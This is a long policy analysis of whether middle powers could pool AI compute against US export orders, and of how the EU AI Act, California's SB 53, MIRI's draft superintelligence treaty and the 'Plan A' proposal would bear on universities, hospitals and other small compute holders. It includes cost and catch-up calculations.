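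The paper recommends that member countries approve each other's investments faster, conduct joint safety research, adopt common rules for reporting incidents and invest jointly in critical minerals. Members might also get preferential access to chips. The United States would lead the coalition, which would be a loose network with no formal institution. The researchers argue that America needs its allies' electricity, sites and capital because its grid is short of capacity and data centres are increasingly unpopular. The allies need American chips, models and money, and a coalition without them would lack the scale to compete with China.

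Under this plan, members would gain tax revenue, local computing capacity and some influence over the rules. They would still depend on the United States for chips and models, and the researchers acknowledge that hosting a foreign company's training does not automatically give a country control over the resulting model.

### Coalitions without Washington

Four days after the paper appeared, a US order showed how much that dependence could matter. It blocked foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty*. It could not check users' nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

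Leicht (2026) estimates in *The Moonshot* that a frontier developer independent of the United States would require roughly $500 billion over four years, mostly from governments. About $275 billion to $300 billion would pay for 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation and the 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centres to hold them. Another $25 billion would buy the most useful parts of existing companies such as Mistral and Cohere. A small group of founders would run the developer like a private company, and each government would appoint a senior official to deal with it.

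Leicht expects the United States to try to break up such a coalition by offering individual members better terms. For example, it might promise Britain large data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls. He therefore wants members to commit most of their money and infrastructure in advance, with no way to withdraw them if they leave. He thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the likeliest founders. Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later, but for now he considers them too dependent on American security guarantees. Leicht would prefer allies to integrate with the American industry, and he accepts that some readers will take his plan as proof that independence is unrealistic.

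Brookings proposes a less ambitious coalition of Europe, Japan and South Korea that would focus on AI for robots, factories and critical infrastructure. It could start with Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors, and would still use American chips and, where convenient, American or Chinese models.

Middle powers can also seek access to frontier AI individually. According to *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026), their three realistic strategies are to ally closely with one superpower, to play the two off against each other, or to build enough compute to develop frontier models at home. The closest examples it gives are Britain, Malaysia and France, respectively. Chatham House thinks the first strategy, alignment in exchange for guaranteed access, is the most coherent choice for many countries. Pooling resources would mainly strengthen the other two, since a group has more to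 bargain with and can afford more chips. Winter-Levy and Leicht warn countries against any strategy that would end their access to imported frontier models.

Combining these strategies may become harder. The EU, Japan and South Korea have joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. Brookings describes a draft US State Department letter stating that members cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The main target seems to be a Chinese organisation, but the wording could also cover an independent coalition of allies. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

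### How much compute a coalition would have

The table adds up the compute of the largest known machines in some plausible coalition members and compares it with the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

| System | Status | H100e | Compared with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | Running, public | 24,000 | 1.4% |
| Alps, Switzerland | Running, public | 11,000 | 0.6% |
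| ABCI 3.0, Japan | Running, public | 6,100 | 0.4% |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | Running, public | 5,400 | 0.3% |
| Bruno, France | Running, owned by Mistral | 34,500 | 2.0% |
| **Total running** | | **81,000** | **4.6%** |
| Seven EU gigafactories | Announced only | At least 700,000 | 40% |
| Noetra, Japan | Announced only | 165,000 | 9% |
| Rest of Britain's 2030 target | Announced only | 104,000 | 6% |
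| **Total announced** | | **About 970,000** | **56%** |

The Noetra figure assumes that each of its 27,500 planned Rubin chips equals six H100s, as Dean projected. The running total leaves out many smaller machines, but even if they doubled the total, the coalition would have less than a tenth of OpenAI's compute. The four public machines alone have less than 3 per cent of OpenAI's compute. Governments would need Mistral's agreement, or a new law, to use Bruno.

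The Carnegie researchers found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres, even counting those that American companies own, together appear to have less computing power than the single campus Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

The machines already running could still train a large model. If all 81,000 H100e were in one place, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. JUPITER alone could do this in four months, but only by turning away all its other users. This gives some support to *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), an Oxford proposal that argues existing and planned compute in Europe and other middle powers would probably be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years. It concedes that keeping up would probably take much more investment. A developer also needs compute for experiments, and the leaders' models keep improving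 in the meantime.

The announced machines would bring the coalition's total to about 1.05 million H100e, but the first gigafactories are unlikely to open before mid-2028. OpenAI's forecast for 2027, taken as 12 gigawatts, would equal about 11 million H100e if its chips were as efficient as those it used in 2025. That is about ten times the coalition's total.

Leicht's 3 million chips would equal about 7 million H100e, which is much closer to the frontier. The project would also need less compute than OpenAI because it would have few customers at first. If OpenAI had 12 gigawatts and still used about half its compute for research, its researchers would have 6 gigawatts, about as much as Leicht's whole project. However, OpenAI hopes to have 12 gigawatts in 2027, while Leicht's project would take four years to build.

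### Whether hosting compute deters a cut-off

The Carnegie researchers suggest that countries hosting AI data centres could gain power similar to that of OPEC, the group of oil exporters. They argue that a bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real damage if it credibly threatened to take that compute offline. In theory, the threat might deter the United States from cutting off the bloc's access to models.

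A host government can quickly cut a data centre's power, but in June 2026 the US government cut off Anthropic's models with only ninety minutes' notice. Local hosting would probably not have helped, because the order depended on the user's nationality and made no exception for users abroad. It would also have covered a copy of Fable 5 running in Paris for French users.

How much a threat is worth depends on how quickly the other side could recover. If a developer's compute normally grows *g*-fold a year and it loses a share *s*, the loss sets it back by:

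delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ ln(g)

OpenAI's compute tripled in each of the two years before 2026. At that rate, losing 5 per cent of its compute would set it back by 17 days, and losing 30 per cent by about four months. The disruption could be worse if the developer had no spare capacity to take over the lost site's work, since a replacement takes roughly two to three and a half years to build. But several large host countries would have to act together to hold back a leading developer for long.

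The financial threat is more serious. Losing a one-gigawatt site would cost its operator between $0.8 billion and $2 billion a month in revenue, depending on whether the estimate uses CoreWeave's actual earnings or the Carnegie model. But companies would bear most of this loss, and the June order had already forced an American company to withdraw its best products worldwide. A government that accepts such losses, or fails to foresee them, will be hard to deter by threatening more. Leicht believes that American officials gave no serious thought to the effect on allies. If he is right, a threat from those allies could have made a difference only if officials had remembered it before issuing the order.

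A country that loses access to a model can switch to an open-weight one. Barczentewicz estimated in *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* that GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was about five to six months behind the models Anthropic withdrew. A government with its own chips could install such a model within days, but adapting the services built around the old one might take much longer. Winter-Levy and Leicht think a country that had become dependent could need months or years, although few essential services rely on frontier AI so far.

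Owning compute is therefore more useful as insurance than as a threat. If each copy of a trillion-weight model needs two eight-GPU servers, 81,000 H100e could run about 5,000 copies. That would probably be enough for hospitals and government offices in several countries, but not for all the companies there. The coalition would need to own the chips or have a firm right to use them, because an American cloud company might have to obey an American order even if the chips are in Europe.

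### Leverage from the chip supply chain

Some middle powers control parts of the chip supply chain that are harder to replace than a data centre. The Netherlands has ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print the smallest features on advanced chips, and Taiwan has TSMC's chip factories. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make the fast memory that AI chips need. Japan supplies other essential materials and equipment.

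An interruption in chip supply could do far more damage than the loss of a few data centres. If no new chips had arrived in 2025, the world's stock of AI compute would have ended the year at a third of its actual size. Taiwan or South Korea could cause a shortage fairly quickly by stopping shipments of processors or memory. A Dutch ban on exporting new chipmaking machines would work more slowly, because factories would keep using the ones they have. However, Winter-Levy and Leicht point out that factories also rely on ASML for repairs and support, so the Netherlands could increase the pressure by stopping those too.

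ASML's monopoly has so far not given the Netherlands much power over Washington. According to guywj's *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht, it brought the Dutch almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls and attracted more American pressure. The United States could retaliate in trade, finance or defence, where the Netherlands is weaker. American export rules also cover some foreign equipment that uses American technology, so Washington already has some control over what other countries' toolmakers can sell.

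A supply ban is also hard to limit to one company, whereas a host country can target a single company's data centre. If South Korea stopped selling memory to Nvidia, South Korean companies would lose a major customer, and the coalition would have trouble getting chips too. Taiwan would be taking an enormous risk by joining a ban, because it relies on American military support.

guywj's answer is to combine these positions and negotiate for access before spending $500 billion on a joint developer. If the coalition held together, it might get access to American models at little cost. If it fell apart, its members would have learned cheaply that the larger project would probably have failed too. The weakness of this plan is its membership. Leicht's likely founders include the Netherlands, as part of the EU, but South Korea and Japan are among the countries he expects to stay out. Without them,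 the coalition would have ASML but neither Korean memory nor Japanese equipment.

Brookings advises against using supply chains as a threat at all, since this could provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It suggests making both sides more aware of how much they need each other. A coalition might then ask for something modest, such as several months' notice before a model is withdrawn, which would give members time to move essential services elsewhere.

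### Cost, delay and rival champions

Leicht's project would cost an average of $125 billion a year, whereas the EU and its member states have offered up to €10 billion in total for the gigafactories. Brookings estimates that even its narrower plan would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could supply only tens of billions. Leicht replies that Germany has taken on similarly large debt before, and that governments would own a valuable company if the project succeeded. Failure would leave them with very little, though, and Winter-Levy and Leicht warn that an underfunded attempt could get stuck just behind the frontier, where it would earn no profit.

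Joint procurement has also been slow. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 GB200s by December. The European Commission announced its gigafactory plan in February 2025 and did not open bidding until July 2026. Leicht points out that Germany built terminals for liquefied natural gas within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis, but Germany was acting alone to meet an immediate shortage, and a coalition would have to agree on sites and budgets first. Brookings suggests letting a large majority of members approve major spending, so that no single country could block it, and having a few governments start with one project that others could join later.

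Countries also want their own companies to lead. *Carney’s Middle Powers Race to Thwart US-China Dominance of AI* (Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues, 2026) reports that South Korea aims to become one of the world's three AI superpowers, which leaves little room for an equal partnership. In Europe, governments compete over which country will host the compute and whose company will receive the money. There are some signs of consolidation. Canada's Cohere agreed in April 2026 to buy Germany's Aleph Alpha, and in December Mistral and ASML announced plans to develop computing capacity together, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). But the Canadian government is investing $1.6 billion in Cohere (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) and may be reluctant to let a joint developer absorb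 it.

Supporters of a joint developer often cite Airbus, the European aircraft maker. Brookings contrasts it with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that produced years of discussion about standards but no competitor to the American companies. Airbus had its own budget, responsibility for a product, and firm orders from customers. Gaia-X had little capital and no single organisation responsible for delivering anything. A compute coalition that only coordinated national programmes would resemble Gaia-X.

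### Whether a joint developer would speed up the race

A new frontier developer could also make AI more dangerous by increasing competition. The Carnegie researchers themselves argue that a closer race puts more pressure on countries to cut corners on safety. They are concerned with China catching up with the democracies, but an independent developer allied with neither side could have a similar effect.

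Even a developer that stayed slightly behind the leaders might provoke them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Leicht considered a coalition that released open models four months behind the American frontier. American officials would have only four months to prepare defences before terrorists and hostile states could get any dangerous new ability. American companies would have the same four months to earn money from a model before a free one undercut it. Both would have a reason to move faster or to obstruct the coalition. The coalition could reduce the security risk by keeping its weights private, but it would then offer less to countries outside the group.

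As long as chip factories are working close to capacity, a coalition's purchases would mostly take chips from other buyers, including the leading developers. This might slow the leaders slightly while adding a competitor. A developer that answered to several governments might also be more cautious than a private company, but Leicht's plan keeps officials out of the developer's technical work so that they do not slow it down.

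The risk is much smaller if countries cooperate on using AI and leave frontier training to others. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that a model near the frontier is good enough for most work in manufacturing, health care and shipping. On that view, a coalition should spend its money on chips to run existing models and on help for the hospitals and firms that use them. The coalition could start with the machines it already has, but it would depend on someone else to publish the next model.

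## Small holders under laws and agreements that limit AI

Today's laws on frontier AI apply mainly to developers of very large new models, so they would bind a coalition that trained its own frontier model but hardly affect one that only ran existing models. Proposed international agreements would go much further. Under one of them, inspectors would visit a university that had three servers with eight H100s each.

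### Whom today's laws cover

Rules on advanced AI can set thresholds for training computation, number of chips or annual revenue. A computation threshold applies to whoever trains the model, even if they rent all their chips. A chip threshold applies to any large enough cluster, even one used only for weather forecasting. A revenue threshold exempts a company that earns little, however many chips it has.

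The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can also apply the label to models below it. The Act does not apply to models that exist solely for scientific research, which exempts most university work.

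Firms that adapt someone else's model usually do not have these duties either. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, such a firm normally counts as the developer of a new model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its computation threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts the developer's later fine-tuning toward it. Every developer above the threshold must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same computation and revenue thresholds, and Illinois also has a revenue test. The version of the New York law that legislators passed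 in 2025 exempted accredited universities doing academic research.

California's revenue test mainly helps new companies with rich investors. A start-up with a gigawatt of chips and no sales could train a far larger model than any university and still avoid the state's heaviest duties. A trading firm with billions in revenue would have no duties under the law if it had never trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

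These laws rely heavily on developers' reports about themselves. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that such reports cannot replace outside oversight. A regulator that receives no report from a small lab may not know whether the lab is below the threshold or has broken the law, though reports from cloud companies could help.

### How long a small cluster takes to reach a threshold

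An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If training achieves 40 per cent of that speed:

seconds of training = operations ÷ (number of H100s × 10¹⁵ × 0.4)

A thousand H100s take about 290 days to perform 10²⁵ operations and about eight years to perform 10²⁶. Ten thousand take a tenth as long. The table applies the same formula to some typical holders.

| Holder | H100e | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
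|---|---|---|---|
| Department with two servers | 16 | 50 years | 500 years |
| Hospital group with 0.1 megawatts | 90 | 9 years | 88 years |
| Harvard's Kempner cluster | 950 | 10 months | 8 years |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 12 days | 4 months |
| Mistral's Bruno | 34,500 | 8 days | 12 weeks |

Harvard would have to reserve its cluster for one user for ten months to cross the European threshold, so university clusters are below it in practice. Mistral could cross it in just over a week.

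A developer can also rent the chips. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million H100-hours, or $14 million at $2.00 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ would cost about $140 million. Many start-ups and a few large university projects could afford the smaller run. As chips become cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more small developers unless lawmakers raise it, and better algorithms will make models trained just below the threshold more capable.

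None of these thresholds counts inference, so they leave out anyone who only runs an open-weight model. This gap may matter more as developers improve their models' answers by using more compute at inference.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, expects AI smarter than humans at everything to cause human extinction if companies build it with today's methods. Its staff drafted a treaty to prevent this, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European threshold, and caps further training of existing models at 10²³. Scher and colleagues call these numbers best guesses and acknowledge that governments do not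 yet have the political will for such an agreement.

Anyone could train freely below 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to show its code and data to the coalition's technical staff and use only methods from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. However, the draft's commentary describes this range as requiring "reporting but not approval", so it is unclear whether approval is required. If it is, either country could block a university's experiment.

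The table shows how the limits would affect some of the jobs small holders do. Its training compute figures are based on six operations per weight per token and, for each Pythia model, 300 billion tokens.

| Job | Operations | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on 1 billion tokens | 4 × 10²⁰ | Free |
| Training Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 5 × 10²¹ | Free |
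| Training Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | 1.2 × 10²² | Inspectors' approval |
| Training a 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ | Banned |

Most academic training and nearly all fine-tuning by ordinary firms would remain unrestricted. The technical staff could also exempt larger runs for uses such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing. But Mistral could not train a new general-purpose model of the size it needs to compete.

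The limit on chips would affect many more holders. Any group of connected or neighbouring chips with more than 16 H100e would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could enter. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 H100s match roughly 50 to 160 home computers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A department with two servers of eight H100s each would be at the limit and could run a trillion-weight model without inspection, but a third server in the same building would put it over.

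Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 chips because that number fits the training limits. They assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, at which 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A higher limit would be easier to enforce. They think authorities could find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, the range that includes their own limit.

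### What inspection would cost small holders

The MIRI draft would let owners keep their chips but require some to move them. A large data centre could stay where it is, while a university or hospital with a few dozen chips might have to move them to someone else's building within 120 days and use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues compare this with renting from a cloud company, which many small holders already do. The arrangement would be harder for a hospital that bought its own machines so that patient records could stay on site, or for a laboratory whose instruments need fast local computing.

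Every covered site would also have to update its inventory every 90 days, get approval before moving a chip, and treat broken chips as working until officials certified their destruction. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use, and ask to rerun a job to check the owner's description of it. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

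These tasks cost a small site much more relative to the value of its computing time. Suppose keeping one inspector present day and night takes five staff at $100,000 each, or $500,000 a year. At $2.00 per H100e per hour, that would be less than 0.1 per cent of the value of Bruno's computing time, 3 per cent for the Kempner cluster and almost 30 per cent for a firm with 100 H100e. Moving small clusters into shared buildings would reduce this cost. Under the draft, the leading member governments pay for the coalition's regular budget.

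Universities would probably lose most from the draft's limits on research, which apply regardless of how much compute a project uses. The coalition could ban work on much more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, on forms of AI beyond machine learning and on better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned work. A doctoral student could break the rule by finding a far better training method on a single GPU, while a team using a thousand chips for drug discovery would not. Governments might also interview researchers who had worked in restricted fields and track their employment.

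Scher and colleagues consider this necessary because better algorithms could otherwise make up for the forbidden chips. But it would rule out much of the work academics want compute for. It could also make it harder for them to check companies' claims, since controlled experiments on why a model works may reveal how to train a better one.

### Countries outside the leading pair

Countries other than the United States and China could join the MIRI agreement, but at first they would have no vote on its governing council. The two founders would set policy by consensus, and each could veto the technical staff's decisions. They could invite other members to discussions or add them to the council later. A member could normally buy AI chips but would need the council's unanimous approval to buy the machines that make them. The Netherlands would therefore need Chinese and American consent before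 ASML sold a machine to South Korea.

Countries that stayed out would lose more. Coalition members would generally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines, and would need permission to sell them many ordinary advanced chips. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though the coalition might end that access too. If a country appeared to be developing superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, then take stronger action to stop it. An independent frontier developer of the kind Leicht proposes would be illegal in member countries, and one based elsewhere would be a target for these measures.

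The drafters want almost every country to join because they think the next group of developers is not far behind. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a joint American and Chinese pause. In a separate post, MIRI argues that the agreement could work without everyone if its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to the cloud. That would require at least Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to join, so these countries have some influence over the terms before they do.

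Some verification plans apply only to larger amounts of compute. A 2025 proposal for six largely independent layers of checks, which Scher and colleagues cite, covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. This roughly matches the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which 4,000 H100s would reach in about ten weeks. The proposal would check declared uses and look for large undeclared ones. Most universities and firms would be too small to fall within its scope, but governments might still need sales records from them to establish that nobody had gathered a large undeclared collection of chips.

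### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, which describes a future in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the group puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that each side could audit. Companies would keep training models there, up to a ceiling that both governments raised together. The blogger, who contributed some of the plan's text, reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

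If the same 1.5 per cent were missing from the 20 million H100e that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025, 300,000 H100e would be unaccounted for. The two governments could overlook a hundred clusters the size of Harvard's and stay well within that number. The planners mainly worry that a government would keep the missing chips for a single secret project, but they calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

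Universities would have more freedom to do research under Plan A than under the MIRI draft. Plan A would require AI developers to make their ideas public, so academics could read about methods that companies now keep secret. Academics would still need time in a licensed data centre to test those ideas on a large scale. Rodriguez and Cox report that the cost of each new data centre would rise by 0.1 to 1 per cent. That is little for a company building a gigawatt site, but a small university could face a higher percentage because some inspection costs do not depend on the size of the data centre.

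Other countries would join later as observers with little say. In return for following the rules, they would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten says including them is not strictly necessary because no other country can do much with AI. The claim is more plausible for training in 2026 than for chip supply, since the plan depends on factories in Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands.

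Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects some readers' objection that tracking chips would create a "global panopticon". Auditing a few thousand large data centres would intrude much less on private life than inspecting homes. But restrictions could later extend to consumers' chips. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one reader says the plan itself raises this possibility if home computing power grows rapidly.

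### How fast a small holder could catch up

A limit on large clusters works only as long as small ones cannot do the same job. A simple formula estimates how long that might last:

years to catch up = ln(size ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

Effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new method trains an equally good model with a third of the operations, the same chips provide three times as much effective compute.

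A holder with 20,000 H100e has slightly less compute than JUPITER. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 85 times as much. How long the smaller holder needs to match that 2025 total depends on how fast its effective compute grows.

| Yearly growth | What could produce it | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Algorithms become three times as efficient; no new chips | 4.0 |
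| 6.75-fold | The same, and the holder's chips grow 2.25-fold, as Dean expected for the world | 2.3 |
| 9-fold | The same, and the holder's chips triple, as the world's stock did in 2025 | 2.0 |
| 16-fold | Algorithms and chips both improve fourfold | 1.6 |

Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate for algorithms from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation language models need to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. That range corresponds to yearly gains of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. With no new chips, the holder would catch up in 7.5 years at the slowest rate and 2.7 years at the fastest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in early 2025 that the yearly gain was about fourfold.

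An average gain may also overstate what small holders would get. One participant in the online discussion of Plan A claims that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, meaning that it saves much more computation in large training runs than in small ones. If the holder in the example got only a tenth of a threefold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, its effective compute would grow by about 12 per cent a year and it would need 40 years. This is an extreme reading, since 20,000 H100e can support fairly large runs, but it shows that the estimate depends on the size of the runs that an improvement helps as well as on the size of the improvement.

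The formula also assumes a fixed target, but the leaders keep adding compute, so a smaller holder with the same algorithms gains on them only if its hardware grows faster than theirs. A holder that tripled its chips while OpenAI quadrupled its own would fall further behind. The formula is therefore most useful when a law or treaty stops the leaders' progress, or for estimating how soon a small holder could build something the leaders already have.

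Other omissions could make the estimate too long. OpenAI divides its chips among experiments, customers and several training runs, so a holder that devoted its whole cluster to one run would not need to match OpenAI's total. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, which Scher and colleagues compare to two years of ordinary progress. Another improvement that large would shorten the four-year estimate to a little over two years.

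Other factors could lengthen the estimate. The small holder needs data, engineers and computing time for experiments, and it may not know the leaders' latest methods. Even if it trained a model as good as theirs, it could run far fewer copies.

The same arithmetic explains why the MIRI draft bans research. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 16 H100e would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than 1 after three years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues conclude that, at that rate, any verification system that wasn't draconian would last only a few years, because consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

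Plan A has a similar but later deadline. Astral Codex Ten warns that verification would break down once someone could train a dangerous AI on academic hardware. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1,800 times as much compute as the Kempner cluster. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a cluster of that size with no new chips would take almost seven years to match OpenAI's 2025 level in effective compute. If governments halved the pace of algorithmic progress, it would take nearly 14. Nobody knows whether that much compute would be enough to train a dangerous model, but these times fit the plan's aim of finishing its main work within a decade or two.

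### Whether better algorithms could undo a limit

The sharpest disagreement over Plan A is whether anyone without a large cluster could discover how to make modest hardware superhumanly capable. In the discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant predicted that researchers who could communicate freely would probably find and publish such a method. A limit on data centres would then come too late, because thousands of small holders could use the method. The participant noted that Google had published the transformer, and wanted security clearances and criminal penalties to prevent such disclosures.

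The history of the transformer partly supports this. Google's researchers trained the largest model in "Attention Is All You Need" on eight GPUs in three and a half days, which many academics could have done. But they also ran many other experiments, and the design's full value became clear only after OpenAI and others trained much larger versions. A small group might therefore find an important idea without being able to build the most dangerous system that uses it.

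Supporters of Plan A think that compute will usually remain the bottleneck. The participant who made the 90 per cent claim thought a small lab was unlikely to reach superintelligence through a new approach that needed little compute. Another argued at first that a small model would remain limited however efficiently it learned, but withdrew the objection after noticing that Plan A deliberately holds algorithms back while allowing more chips. This may leave easy improvements undiscovered, and whoever found one would gain more than if researchers had been making such improvements all along.

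The plan tries to reduce this risk by regulating research and requiring companies to publish their ideas. Companies have less reason to search for an advantage that competitors can copy, but publication also gives their ideas to every university and small firm. A participant who had interviewed Dean for a podcast reported that Dean agreed that slowing algorithmic progress would have to depend mainly on regulation, not openness.

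Regulators may not be able to do that. Another participant imagined an American agency with 200 staff trying to decide whether an Indian company's paper on training data had hidden an important advance, while complaints arrived about bias, persuasion and the environment. By the time the agency acted, other companies would have copied the method. The participant doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. Halving the pace would double the four-year estimate to eight years in the example of 20,000 H100e with no new chips.

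This critic would restrict chips instead, because factories and GPUs are physical objects that officials can count. Another participant favoured letting research continue while tightly limiting the supply of compute, and thought this could often gain 15 to 30 years. Academics could still publish freely, but small holders would struggle to replace old machines. In the strictest version, governments would destroy the chip factories. If most GPUs fail after about five years, as its advocate believes, many university clusters would stop working within a few years of the last delivery. The AI Futures Project replied that a secret project with 100,000 GPUs would then be more dangerous than under Plan A, because nobody else would have enough compute to compete with it.

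MIRI proposes restricting research as well as compute. Its argument is strongest for sudden discoveries, which would give inspectors little time to react. But the ban would have to be enforced in thousands of laboratories, and it would make it harder for outsiders to judge AI companies' safety claims. The AI Futures Project raised a similar objection to limits on what researchers may tell each other, though it said it was open to such limits if they had enough political support and the harm could be reduced.

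One participant warned that a newly published technique could make open-weight models that people have already downloaded more dangerous. Governments cannot recall those models, so the MIRI draft limits how much further training their holders may do. But the 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored could reach that limit of 10²³ operations in about ten weeks at the speed the draft assumes. The limit would therefore protect against large modifications only if the techniques available to small holders did not improve much.

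## Should other holders be modelled as passive or active?

A forecaster who treats small compute holders as passive leaves out decisions they might make, such as closing a data centre or publishing a model. Treating them as active includes those decisions but requires guessing what each holder wants and how the leading developers would respond. A forecaster can reasonably treat most small holders as passive when predicting who will train the most capable models. For narrower questions, a few may need to be treated as active because they could change the leading developers' plans, at least for a time.

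### Shares and price-takers

The simplest way to model other holders as passive is to assign them whatever share is left over, as Dean's forecast does with "Rest of the US" and "Rest of the world". He gives reasons for each large company's purchases. For example, Microsoft buys more chips because OpenAI needs them, while Meta's share falls because its mostly open-source models earn too little to justify the same spending. He doesn't model decisions by the two remaining groups, so the calculation would not change if Malaysia banned new data centres or CoreWeave refused to serve OpenAI.

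Dean expects China to combine its scattered compute into one national effort and put 90 per cent of that compute into developing advanced AI, a possibility he does not model for the other scattered holders. He expects the compute behind that effort to rise from about 2 per cent of the world total to 12 per cent, while Chinese users' overall share stays at about 13 per cent through 2027.

Economists have a more detailed model that treats small actors as passive, called the dominant firm with a competitive fringe. One large seller sets the price. The fringe is made up of many sellers too small to affect that price, so each decides only how much to sell at it. The large seller estimates how much customers would buy at each price, subtracts what the fringe would supply, and picks the price that maximizes its profit on the rest.

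Suppose the hyperscalers rent out compute as if they were one company, and a hundred equal neoclouds form the fringe. Let *p* be the price in dollars per H100e per hour, and count compute in millions of H100e. With invented numbers:

- customers' demand = 18 − 4*p*
- the fringe's supply = 2*p*
- demand left for the dominant firm = 18 − 6*p*

If the dominant firm's costs are $1 per H100e per hour, its hourly profit in millions of dollars is (*p* − 1) × (18 − 6*p*), which is highest at a price of $2.00. Customers then rent 10 million H100e, 6 million from the dominant firm and 4 million from the fringe.

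The fringe as a whole has a large effect on the price, since the dominant firm would charge $2.75 without it, but closing one of the hundred neoclouds would raise the price by only half a cent. The neoclouds also would not gain by withholding compute together. If half of them stopped renting, the price would rise to $2.30, but the fringe's total revenue would fall from $8 million to about $5.3 million an hour. They would need a political reason to do it, and the model does not include political motives.

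The same reasoning applies when a university buys chips, since its order is too small to change the price.

### What makes a holder active

A holder is active if other players' best options depend on what it might choose. Suppose a Gulf government can leave a foreign data centre alone or close it during a dispute. If the developer using the site would run the same work there regardless, the modeller loses nothing by treating the government as passive. But if the developer would keep its most valuable weights elsewhere in case of a closure, the government is active, because it affects the outcome even if it never closes the site.

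Each holder modelled as an active player makes the model much larger. With three options each, five players can produce 243 combinations of choices and ten can produce 59,049. The modeller also needs to know how every player ranks the results, but can describe a passive holder with only a share of compute or a supply curve. Modellers therefore often treat small holders as passive for convenience, and may have no firm view about what those holders could do.

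### The case for treating them as passive

Most of these holders have too little compute for any one of their decisions to matter. If Mistral switched off its Bruno cluster, for example, the leading developers would have one fewer small competitor but would still have all their own chips.

Neoclouds have far more compute, but their long contracts and debts leave them little choice in how to use it. They behave much like fringe firms, renting their chips to whoever can pay.

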